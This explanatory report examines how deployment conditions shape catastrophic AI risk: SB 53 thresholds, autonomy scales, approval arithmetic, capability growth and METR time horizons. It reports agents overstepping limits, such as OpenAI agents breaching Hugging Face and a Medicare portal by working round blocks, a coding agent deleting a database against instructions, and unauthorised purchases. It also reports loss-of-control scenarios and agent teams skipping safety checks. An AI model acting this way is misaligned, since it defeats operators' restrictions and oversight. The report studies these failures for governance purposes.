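# How deployment conditions change catastrophic AI risk, and the governance they call for

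## What makes an AI risk catastrophic, and why deployment matters

A catastrophic AI risk is the risk that developing or using an AI system will contribute to mass death or very large economic loss. The systems at issue are mostly general-purpose ones, built on models that developers train on huge quantities of text, images and code, and that can write, program and answer scientific questions. Many now work as agents, which pursue a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line, with little or no human oversight. A model's abilities limit the harm it could cause, but how close it comes to that limit depends on its deployment, meaning the tools, users and safeguards it operates with.

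An electricity company could give one model two jobs. As a drafting assistant, it writes letters and reports, and an employee reads every draft before sending it. As an agent, it holds credentials for the power grid's control systems and can switch equipment on and off by itself. The model has the same weights (the numbers that training sets and that determine its output) in both jobs. An error in a letter takes the employee a few minutes to correct, but the same kind of error at the controls could black out a city before anyone has read the log.

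### Where the threshold lies

In September 2025, California enacted Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which regulates developers of the most advanced AI models and sets numerical thresholds for catastrophic risk. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the law's text in AGORA's online archive of AI legislation, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with one of these models will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person had done it; or evading the control of its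 developer or user.

The list narrows the definition considerably. If a grid agent causes a deadly blackout by mistake while doing what its operator authorised, the event arguably fits none of the three kinds, however many people die. The law also excludes lawful federal government activity, which includes much military use.

The number 50 is a legislative choice. An earlier California Assembly committee analysis described a bill with a threshold of more than 100 people; a later Assembly analysis has 50, with the $1 billion unchanged. Some researchers use a far higher threshold. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) reserves the term for widespread harm such as several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order. The 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway by the cult Aum Shinrikyo illustrates the gap. It killed 13 people and seriously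 injured 5,800, according to *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023). If an advanced model had supplied expert help, the attack would have exceeded California's threshold a hundred times over but fallen far short of Chin's.

The lower threshold suits regulators better, because a threshold of millions of deaths would give them almost nothing to observe until it was too late. But it puts a bad industrial accident and a global pandemic in the same class, even though measures that make sense against the accident may be useless against the pandemic.

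Existential risk is the part of catastrophic risk that would be permanent for humanity. Extinction is the obvious case, and Hendrycks and colleagues also include an irreversible dystopia. Existential risks differ from other catastrophic risks as much in whether humanity could recover as in size. A month-long national blackout, for example, could kill many thousands of people, but the survivors would rebuild the grid.

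### The model, the system and the deployment

In everyday speech, "the AI" can mean a model, such as GPT-5, or a system, such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat interface, content processing, web access and links to other applications. This example comes from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) with advisers nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. Developers also add "scaffolding", software around the model that lets it plan ahead and act on other programs.

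Such additions can change the risk without any retraining. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) note that people quickly adapted GPT-4, a model with no autonomy of its own, to browse the web, design and carry out chemistry experiments, and operate other AI models. Testing GPT-4 as a chatbot would have missed most of these abilities.

For this reason, specialists in risk modelling, who trace how a hazard could lead to harm and estimate how likely that is, mostly assess the whole system. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) explicitly includes tools, scaffolding and interfaces in what needs assessment. The paper, which grew out of a workshop with 22 experts, also reports that the field has no agreed best method. The established techniques come from nuclear and aerospace engineering, where engineers can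 specify most failures in advance, but nobody can yet do that for a general-purpose system in an open-ended setting.

Deployment includes use inside the company that built the model, though the word often means release to customers. SB 53 uses "deploy" only for access by third parties and deals with internal use in separate provisions. But a model can write code and have access to valuable systems at its developer before any customer sees it. In the summer of 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating breached the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI wrote in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) that the incident combined a misaligned goal (one that conflicts with what people intended), the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The panel's immediate lesson was that people had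 overlooked basic cybersecurity practices, but it was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and hide what they do.

### Four routes to catastrophe

Hendrycks and colleagues sort catastrophic risks by cause: a person's intention (misuse), something internal to the AI system (loss of control), an accident in the organisation that builds or runs it (organisational failure), or a contest whose structure pushes everyone to move quickly (competitive pressure). Other authors divide the field differently, but this division is useful because each kind of risk depends on different features of a deployment.

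Misuse requires very little autonomy from an AI system. In 2022 researchers took a system for designing medicines, which normally penalised toxic molecules, and changed it to reward them. Hendrycks and colleagues recount that within six hours it had generated 40,000 candidate chemical warfare agents, including the known nerve agent VX. The system had no credentials and no plan, and somebody would still have had to make the substance and spread it. Because a person supplies the intent and does the physical work in misuse, Chin classes weapons of this sort as a risk that stems from humans, with the capable model as the hazard they exploit. The risk therefore depends on how much relevant information the model can provide, who can reach it and how well its safeguards hold. For misuse, the drafting assistant may even be the more dangerous of the two deployments. If it is open to the public and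 strong in biology, it offers more to a would-be poisoner than an agent behind a utility's login.

Loss of control requires more autonomy. Bengio and colleagues write in the 2026 safety report that a system must have capabilities that could undermine human control, a propensity to use them that way, and a deployment environment where it has, or can gain, the opportunity. The UN panel found the same combination in the Hugging Face breach. A drafting assistant can do little beyond misleading the employee who reads its every sentence, whereas the grid agent can act before anyone reviews its decision.

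Experts disagree about how likely a severe loss of control is. Some consider human extinction a plausible outcome, while others hold that AI systems will never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. The 2026 report attributes this disagreement to different expectations about what AI systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave and where people will deploy them. It also distinguishes a passive form of loss of control, in which people gradually lose control because they rely on AI for so many decisions, without any system resisting them.

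An organisation can cause a disaster even with a well-behaved model and honest staff. Hendrycks and colleagues cite Chernobyl, Three Mile Island and the Challenger space shuttle, and describe how an AI developer might accidentally leak a model, have it stolen or suppress employees' concerns. The conditions that matter here are the complexity of the operation and the quality of the checks on it. At the electricity company, an engineer could cause a disaster by connecting the agent to the live grid instead of the test copy.

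Competitive pressure increases risk through the other three conditions. The 2024 paper by Bengio and colleagues describes how, once autonomous systems work faster and more cheaply than people do, companies, governments and militaries may have to deploy them widely and cut back on costly human checking, or lose to rivals that do. The electricity company that drops the approval step because a competitor has dropped it removes the person who would have caught the error, even though the company is no more malicious than before and its model is no less aligned.

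### Deployment context, affordances and permissions

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, propose three terms for describing deployments. The deployment context is the combination of an environment and a use. A model that transcribes old documents in a military archive shares its environment with one that helps to select targets, but only the second is a high-stakes deployment. An affordance is a means by which the system can affect the world, such as an internet connection or an email account. A permission is an authorisation to use an affordance in a given way. For example, an agent with access to a social media site might be permitted to read posts but not to publish them. To publish, it would need both access to the site and permission to post.

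On their account, a context is high-stakes if a malfunction could do severe harm and failures tend to spread because the setting is complex or leaves people little time to react. They give critical infrastructure, the military and AI research itself as examples. They include AI research because AI systems that speed up the building of better AI systems could cause capabilities to rise very rapidly. This use takes place largely within the developers' own organizations.

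The 2026 safety report lists three similar factors for loss-of-control risk: criticality, access and permissions. Criticality is the importance of the systems the AI interacts with. Access is the resources and channels through which the AI can affect the world, which closely matches Apollo's affordances. Permissions are the same in both frameworks. The drafting assistant scores low on all three because it touches nothing critical and can only write a draft, which it may not send, while the grid agent scores high on all three. Most real deployments fall in between, such as an agent that can read every sensor on the grid but must ask an engineer before it changes a setting.

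Such limits are attractive because operators can set them before the science is settled. Stix and colleagues argue that researchers do not agree on which capabilities could lead to loss of control or at what level each becomes dangerous, but an operator can already decide whether an agent needs an email account. They concede that every restriction makes the agent less useful, and that a sufficiently capable system might persuade people to relax the restrictions or find its own way round them. The terms can also overlap, because an agent that can create cloud accounts and manage credentials can give itself resources and privileges that nobody listed at the start.

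### Degrees of loss of control

Writers use "loss of control" for events ranging from a shopping assistant disobeying instructions to human extinction. To clarify the term, Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, only 12 of which were concrete enough for an estimate of economic cost. They placed these 12 on axes of severity (how many people an event affects and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it has begun).

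The resulting scale has three degrees. A deviation causes limited harm and is easy to stop. Two examples are a coding system that deleted a company's production database against explicit instructions, and an OpenAI agent that made a purchase when its user had asked it only to find the cheapest option. Bounded loss of control does great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. In one scenario, an AI system locks administrators out of critical systems, and hospitals and ports slow drastically until people take the machines offline. Strict loss of control is permanent and total, as in human extinction.

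The line between deviation and bounded loss of control is about $1.4 billion. This is the inflation-adjusted value of $1 billion, the highest economic threshold for a national-level event in a 2011 risk assessment by the US Department of Homeland Security. It is close to California's threshold. The upper line is existential catastrophe, which the study puts at $550 trillion as an illustration. Eight of the 12 scenarios are bounded and four are strict, and the least costly would cause $30 billion in damage. The published loss-of-control scenarios are far larger than anything that had happened when the study appeared.

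These scores warrant some caution. Each is calculated as 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴), so a tenfold rise in cost adds only about 7 points. The $1.4 billion line scores 62 and the least costly scenario scores 71. A more serious problem is that the study uses the same cost estimate for severity and persistence. All 12 points must therefore fall on one diagonal, and the graph cannot show an event that is severe but brief, or mild but impossible to stop. Severity and persistence are still useful as separate ideas. If the grid agent trips a substation and an engineer resets it within the hour, the event is a deviation. If the agent has also changed the credentials so that engineers cannot get back in, the damage in the first hour may be the same, but the event is moving toward the next degree.

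### Five deployment conditions

Five conditions strongly affect which of these outcomes a given model can cause. Two of them, capability growth and competition between states, arise outside any single deployment but change what happens within it.

- Autonomy is how much a system does without a person approving each step, and it decides whether an error meets a human reader before it takes effect.
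- Capability growth is the rise in what models can do, which can make permissions that were safe for one model unsafe for its successor.
- Access to critical infrastructure (systems such as power, water, health, finance and military command, whose failure endangers many people) raises the damage that a single error or intruder can do.
- Audit quality is how reliably an examination, usually by outsiders, finds a dangerous model or deployment before it causes harm.
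- Competition between states is the pressure on governments to field AI sooner, and with fewer checks, than they would if no rival were doing the same.

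## How autonomy changes the risk

The employee who reads the drafting assistant's letters provides an approval step, a chance to see what the system is about to do and stop it. Systems become more autonomous as operators remove these steps, usually to save time.

The most direct effect of autonomy is that the system acts on its errors. When no engineer has to approve the grid agent's commands, the agent carries out a wrong command that it could otherwise only have suggested.

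As autonomy increases, AI systems also begin to act faster than people can review their actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 software developers who use AI coding agents, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code the agents produced. Only 20% reported logging or auditing what their agents did. Code can sit unused until someone has time to read it, but a command sent to a circuit breaker takes effect immediately.

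The remaining effect appears when something blocks the agent. A chatbot that cannot answer a question stops, and its user decides what to do next. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide on agents' permission requests, reports that agents are designed to look for alternative paths after a user denies a request. Users mostly want agents to look for alternatives, as a good research assistant does when a link is dead. But a dead link and a deliberate restriction can both produce an error message, and an agent that works around dead links may also work around restrictions.

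### A scale of autonomy

Engineers have sorted automation into levels for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice from a ten-level scale for remotely operated undersea equipment to the levels now used for self-driving cars. For AI agents, it adopts the five-level scale in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), which names each level after the role left to the user. That paper illustrates the scale with one agent and one request, for a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

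- Level 1, operator: the user plans and does the research, while the agent suggests search terms or summarises a page on request. It takes no action that the user has not asked for or approved.
- Level 2, collaborator: the agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they divide the work. The user can take over the agent's part at any time.
- Level 3, consultant: the agent plans and carries out the work, and asks the user for preferences and expert advice along the way. The user can pause it or request changes, but may have no means of taking over.
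- Level 4, approver: the agent turns to the user only when it needs something it cannot supply, such as a password or a signature on a consequential action.
- Level 5, observer: the user can read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch, and nothing else. When the agent meets an obstacle it keeps trying until it has solved the problem or found a way to avoid it.

The drafting assistant is at level 1 and the grid agent is at level 5. The model, tools and request are the same throughout the example because Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from capability. An operator worried about a strong model can therefore run it at level 2 without waiting for a weaker one. Feng and colleagues also separate autonomy from the range of things an agent can do, so a program that does sums all night unsupervised is highly autonomous but almost harmless.

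The scale classifies an agent by its design, so it can be wrong when users don't behave as the design assumes. An approver who clicks "yes" without reading turns a level 4 agent into a level 5 agent. Feng and colleagues call this rubber-stamping and leave open how to prevent it.

### The arithmetic of unreviewed actions

Suppose each action has an independent probability q of being a serious error. The chance that n actions include no serious error is (1−q)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one is 1−(1−q)ⁿ. If q is 1 in 10,000, that chance is about 1% over 100 actions and 63% over 10,000. An agent can take that many actions within days. DeBardeleben (2026) notes in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* that the breach of Hugging Face involved roughly 17,600 actions over several days.

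A reviewer who stops nine errors in ten lowers q to 1 in 100,000, which reduces the chance of a serious error over 10,000 actions to about 10%. If the reviewer gets tired and reads only half the requests, only 45% of errors are stopped and most of the benefit disappears.

| Actions | No review | Reviewer stops 90% of errors | Reviewer reads only half the requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
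| 1,000 | 9.5% | 1.0% | 5.4% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 9.5% | 42% |

The assumption that errors are independent is convenient but often false. An agent that has misread a wiring diagram will make the same mistake at every substation the diagram covers. If errors arrive ten at a time, with the average number unchanged, the chance of any error in 10,000 actions drops from 63% to about 10%, but any run with errors now contains at least ten. For a power grid, this is arguably worse, because operators plan for the loss of one component far more readily than for the loss of ten. The error rate q also isn't constant. It may rise when an agent meets an obstacle and improvises, or when it builds on an earlier, uncorrected mistake.

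The reviewer's misses are not independent either. Of the developers who answered Wu and colleagues, 51% found it hard to spot problems in code that looked plausible, so reviewers are likely to miss the same kind of error each time. Also, 64% often approved at least one type of agent action, such as running a privileged command or reading a sensitive file, without looking closely, as did 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code. People who worked on safety-critical systems were less careful than the rest with six of the seven types of action. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy tended to look less closely and showed no sign of making up for it with other safeguards. These self-reports come from a sample that was not meant to be representative and cannot establish causation, but they give little reason to expect a reviewer to catch 90% of problems.

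Reports of actual damage support the same conclusion. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, sometimes to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed the command but not its effect on the files, so even an attentive user could not have made an informed decision.

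Users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, approve 93% of its permission requests, according to Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion*. This often-cited figure is weak evidence of careless review, because if only 1 action in 10,000 is a serious error, a perfect reviewer would also approve nearly everything. The way supervision changes with experience is more informative. New users let the agent run on full automatic approval about 20% of the time, and experienced users over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt it more often, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code*. They have moved their supervision from before the action to during it, which works well for actions that are slow or easy to undo.

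### The Medicare portal breach

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's universal health insurance scheme. In an internal test, OpenAI had given the agent an ordinary research task, to find information about public spending on medicines. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports, from documents tabled in parliament, that the internal agent lacked the safeguards usual in public models. It had first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then got past the restrictions on the Medicare portal, which researchers use for aggregate figures.

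The agent read parts of the portal's internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI's review found no evidence that it had seen patient records, personal information or credentials, deleted data, or kept a way to get back in. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor", as Information Age reported in *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The breach was a deviation, the lowest of three degrees on the severity scale that Stix and colleagues propose.

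The delay in reporting the breach is more troubling than the damage it did. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing what it described as billions of evaluation and training runs. It notified the government on 10 September, twelve weeks after the breach, by emailing a mailbox meant for tip-offs from the public. Government staff noticed the email the next day and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. OpenAI attributed the gap between discovery and notification to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. Government systems also failed to detect the intrusion, the prime minister acknowledged, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). In November the government accepted 18 recommendations from a review. One is that officials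 consider deadlines for reporting such incidents, but the review creates no duty to report, according to EconoTimes's *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026).

Other agents had been doing similar things for months. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, searched the public records of a web security service and found three attempted intrusions in May and June 2026. The targets were a university library in New Mexico, a site that publishes US government data, and the same Australian health institute. In *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) write that the agents were doing routine data retrieval and turned to hacking only after other methods failed. They found no evidence that any attempt succeeded, though the records are incomplete. They link two of the three attempts to a group of agents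 that OpenAI has confirmed as its own. In the clearest early case of agents working around access limits, on 6 March, an agent looking for Thai drug-enforcement statistics tried a more elaborate method each time the last one failed.

*AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026), published by the same team a week later, reports that agents sent more than 200,000 requests to a US Department of Education site on 17 June, including one crude and unsuccessful attempt to break in. They were apparently trying to answer one benchmark question about school counsellors and bullying in four states. The department said its services were unaffected, and the researchers found no case in these records of an agent reaching non-public information. Still, the number of requests gives some idea of how large n can become when nobody is approving the steps.

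### Why teams of agents can be less safe

The Medicare agent did more than anyone had asked. Teams of agents can fail in the opposite way, when each member does its own job and nobody checks the whole. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single coding agent with a team of one manager and eight coders, all running the same model. The comparison covered five of Anthropic's Claude models, usually with about 30 runs for each model and arrangement.

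In the main task, the agents had 400 synthetic intensive-care records and had to build a program that decides which patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The agents were told to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and to keep the average cost per patient at or below $1,000. No program could do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, and treating just 27 of them, the fewest that would meet the 95% goal, brings the average cost to $1,445. The agents therefore had to choose between safety and money, and the researchers measured the share of sepsis cases that each program caught.

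With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, that share was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. Stronger models did not make worse teams on every task, however. When the task was to build a news recommender from articles whose most popular items were mostly misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models' teams fell 12 to 17 points short of single agents. An operator therefore cannot infer how a team will behave from tests of the model on its own, or even from tests of a team on a different task.

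Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to someone else. Teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real data, to discover that it was missing patients, and to fix it when they did. Single agents scored 24 points higher on average across the five models. When the researchers controlled for testing, discovery and attempted repair, the difference shrank to 4 points, so these behaviours account for about 84% of it. The link was weaker in the recommender task, where the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

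Two measures together helped most. The manager wrote a safety specification for the whole system and made one coder the safety lead, responsible for meeting it and authorized to change any file. This brought the teams back to single-agent levels in the sepsis task and within a few points of them in the recommender task, except with Opus 4.6, which remained 8 points behind. A group chat helped somewhat with the strongest models, but neither chat nor mutual review worked reliably, even when reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. The safety lead's success supports the explanation better than the regression does, because the researchers changed who was responsible and the outcome changed with it. However, they tested only Claude models, and only on tasks that force a conflict between safety and cost.

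### Poor engineering or dangerous agency?

A sceptic can accept all of this and still see the incidents as ordinary security failures with an unusual intruder, not as evidence that AI agents are dangerous. Laura Ellis of the security company Arctic Wolf told ITPro that "security fundamentals remain unchanged", and recommended strict permissions and continuous monitoring. DeBardeleben, who works at Los Alamos National Laboratory, objects to the claim that the agent in the Hugging Face breach "went rogue". He writes that it kept pursuing its assigned objective after the containment had failed. If so, talk of rogue AI shifts attention away from the people who set the task and built the sandbox.

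Much of the evidence fits the sceptic's view. The agents in the Australian and American cases were looking for data their tasks called for, and nothing in the public record suggests an aim beyond finishing the task. The Medicare portal was outdated, and the minister responsible has asked for its data to be moved to a better-protected platform. OpenAI could have monitored its own tests more closely. The team study also partly supports this view, since assigning clear responsibilities is a matter of good organisation.

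Agents from developers other than OpenAI also try to work round obstacles, so one company's carelessness doesn't fully explain the behaviour. Transluce's *Incident Investigations* lists a volunteer's report of MiniMax, GLM and Grok models trying to get round website restrictions during benchmark runs. Nobody has established that any of them succeeded, and dodging a bot check is much less serious than breaking into a server.

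Working defences did not always stop the agents from getting what they were looking for either. At the Australian health institute, a firewall blocked them as intended, but they fetched the file from another of the institute's servers, as Help Net Security reports in *OpenAI agent hacking spree widens to Australia, targeting government website*. The file was public and no harm followed.

The sceptics seem right about motive and about most of the remedies, but they are wrong to treat engineering and agency as rival explanations. A flaw in an old server does no harm until something probes it. Over thousands of runs, agents that probe whatever blocks them will find more such flaws than agents that stop and ask. DeBardeleben himself says that the Hugging Face breach does not make alignment irrelevant.

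None of these incidents came close to a catastrophe. ITWeb reports that the Vienna Agentic Incidents Database has recorded only 30 incidents involving autonomous agents since 2022. That total is probably too low, because news of the Medicare breach took twelve weeks to reach the affected government.

### Limits, approvals and human attention

The simplest response is to limit how long an agent may run. In the arithmetic above, stopping after 1,000 actions instead of 10,000 reduces the chance of a serious error from 63% to about 10%, as much as a reviewer who stops nine errors in ten. The chance stays lower only if somebody examines the work before the agent starts again, because ten unexamined runs of 1,000 actions bring it back to 63%. Limiting the number of agents works in the same way, since a hundred agents taking a hundred actions each take 10,000 in total. Such limits are easy to enforce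 from outside the agent, but they take away much of what operators are paying for. The research company Forrester says that agents can now work independently for days or even months, according to ITWeb.

Approval can be required for only some actions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for agents that pause before consequential actions, give a person structured information, and resume only after an explicit, recorded decision. DeBardeleben would set the threshold for approval partly by how hard an action is to undo, and would not let the process that proposes an action be its only approver. Under such a rule, the grid agent could read sensors and adjust settings that an engineer can easily restore without asking for approval, but would have to ask before cutting power to a hospital.

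The main reason to require approval for only some actions is time. At 30 seconds each, approving 10,000 actions takes 83 hours, or about two working weeks. If only 200 of them are irreversible, an engineer could spend five minutes on each of those and finish in 17 hours. But someone still has to identify the 200. Feng and colleagues warn that an agent may not reliably recognise which of its actions are consequential, so the operator would do better to list them in advance and enforce the list outside the agent. This is practical when the agent operates a circuit breaker, but harder when it uses a general-purpose computer, where a command that looks harmless can run a script that deletes everything.

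Even selective supervision is tiring. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 83% of developers said agents had reduced their workload, yet 63% rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding. More than half of their answers about what would persuade them to grant more autonomy called for agents with firm limits, visible actions or reversible changes. Attackers could also exploit reviewers' fatigue. The Singapore Consensus cites Google DeepMind work on potential attacks that would wear reviewers down with requests or show them a harmless-looking summary of a harmful action.

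## How fast capability growth changes the risk

The speed of capability growth is a risk in its own right, separate from the level of capability, because people design safeguards, tests and laws for the models they currently have. For example, an operator might list the grid agent's irreversible actions and require approval for each, but the next model may be able to do damage in ways the list leaves out.

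Policymakers could once name tasks that people found easy and AI could not do, such as recognising an object in a photograph. *AI Has Been Surprising for Years* (Karnofsky, 2025) argues that AI no longer has stable, well-understood limits of this kind. This makes regulation hard to time. Regulators struggle to write rules for a risk that does not exist yet, but if they wait until they understand it well, the risk may already be too high.

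Professional assessors fall behind too. The International AI Safety Report was meant to be annual. The first edition appeared in January 2025, but by October its leaders had published an early update, as *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) explains. Over those months, the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from over 100 fields, rose from about 5% to about 25%.

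### The capability-control gap

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, describe the problem as a difference between two quantities that change over time:

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

C_AI is the ability of AI systems to do things with serious consequences. C_control is the combined ability of developers, governments, institutions and technical systems to understand, test, monitor, constrain and interrupt AI systems. If C_AI rises faster than C_control, the gap between them, G, widens. Control may still be adequate as the gap widens, because existing safeguards may have margin to spare. A constant gap may also already be unsafe.

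Sienicki and Sienicki also warn that neither quantity has an agreed measure, so G is conceptual shorthand that nobody can calculate. More data alone would not fix this, because whether the gap is widening can depend on the scale used. Suppose capability scored 10, 20 and 40 in three successive years, and control scored 8, 16 and 32. By subtraction, the gap grows from 2 to 8. On a logarithmic scale, the usual choice for exponential growth, the gap stays the same because both scores double every year.

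### How an assessment ages

Estimating how outdated an assessment will be when someone acts on it requires tracking only one measurable ability. If that ability doubles every d months and a review takes r months, the ability will have grown by a factor of 2^(r/d) by the time of the decision.

| Time from test to decision | Doubling every 3 months | Every 4 months | Every 7 months | Every 12 months |
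|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 6 months | 4 | 2.8 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| 12 months | 16 | 8 | 3.3 | 2 |
| 24 months | 256 | 64 | 11 | 4 |

A six-month review is tolerable if the ability being reviewed doubles once a year, but close to useless if it doubles every three months. Halving the doubling time squares the factor by which the ability grows in those six months, so a review process that has worked for years can fail quite suddenly.

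The formula describes the newest models. A model that its developer freezes during the review mostly stays the same, so an approval of that model goes out of date slowly. A finding that "current models cannot do this", or a law based on one, goes out of date by the full factor. So does a utility's confidence in its defences, because attackers will use whatever model is newest. Risk does not rise in proportion to ability, since a fourfold rise in an ability may change nothing or may make an attack feasible for the first time.

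### Measuring growth by task length

The best-known measurements of growth come from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method. METR pays skilled people to carry out well-specified tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of each task. It then runs each AI agent on the same tasks, six times each, and fits a curve to the results:

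p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the agent's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, β is how steeply p falls as tasks get longer, and h is the task length at which p is 50%, which METR calls the 50% time horizon. The horizon measures task difficulty, not the agent's working time, since agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they can do. An agent with a two-hour horizon also can't do everything a person can do in two hours. On tasks near its horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

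The table's figures come from Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, except for the last row, which is from METR's spring 2026 measurements.

| Model | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (the original ChatGPT) | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 4 minutes |
| o1 (December 2024) | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12 hours |
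| Claude Mythos Preview (2026) | about 16 hours or more |

The last two rows are very uncertain. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6 runs from about 5 to 66 hours, and METR warns that its 2026 task suite cannot measure reliably above 16 hours, because the best models failed too few of the tasks. When METR enlarged the suite in January, people had completed only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours, and the times for the other 26 were estimates (METR, 2026).

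AI time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. More recently they have doubled about every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The speed surprised even people who work with the data. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, forecast a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, Opus 4.6 had reached 12 hours, and she judged her forecast much too conservative (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

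METR published its newest results, based on much longer and more open-ended tasks, on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Some capabilities kept growing exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that need judgement. When models had to design new AI evaluations, for example, METR's staff found none of the designs useful.

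*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the trend to account for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were less certain, because a systematic error in the human times as large as the spread between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The ageing formula needs only the doubling time, so it relies on the more robust estimate.

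A steady doubling time can also hide large changes in how fast the underlying ability is growing. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Much of the increase from GPT-4 to o1 fell within this easier range.

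### Measuring research judgement

METR's tasks mostly test whether an agent can do work that someone else has specified. AI research also requires choosing which experiments to run. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested that skill separately on eight research problems. The model under test proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a second model, the same in every run, wrote and ran the code. Each attempt had 40 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip. The researchers recruited 24 human experts, at least two per problem, and used the best expert attempt on each problem as the baseline.

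Their main measure is the compute multiplier. If the expert needs 20 chip-hours to reach a score and the model needs 10, the multiplier is 2. The best of the 20 models, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). The multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every 3.0 months after that (interval 1.7 to 5.0). At the recent rate, it would grow by a factor of 4 during a six-month review, with a range from 2.3 to about 12.

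A second measure from the same runs shows much slower growth. The quality of a model's final result, regardless of how long it took, has doubled every 14.6 months with no sign of acceleration, or grown by a factor of 1.3 every six months. Models are reaching a given result far sooner, while the best result they can reach improves slowly. A regulator worried that attackers will do known things faster should use the short doubling time, but one worried about new kinds of attack has more reason to use the long one.

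The problems were deliberately easy to score, unlike much real research. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring function on four problems, the multipliers of two models fell by about half, although with so few problems the drop was not statistically significant. None of the 540 official model submissions they classified contained a truly new component, but neither did any of the experts' submissions, so the short format may explain this as much as the models' limitations do.

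### When AI speeds up AI research

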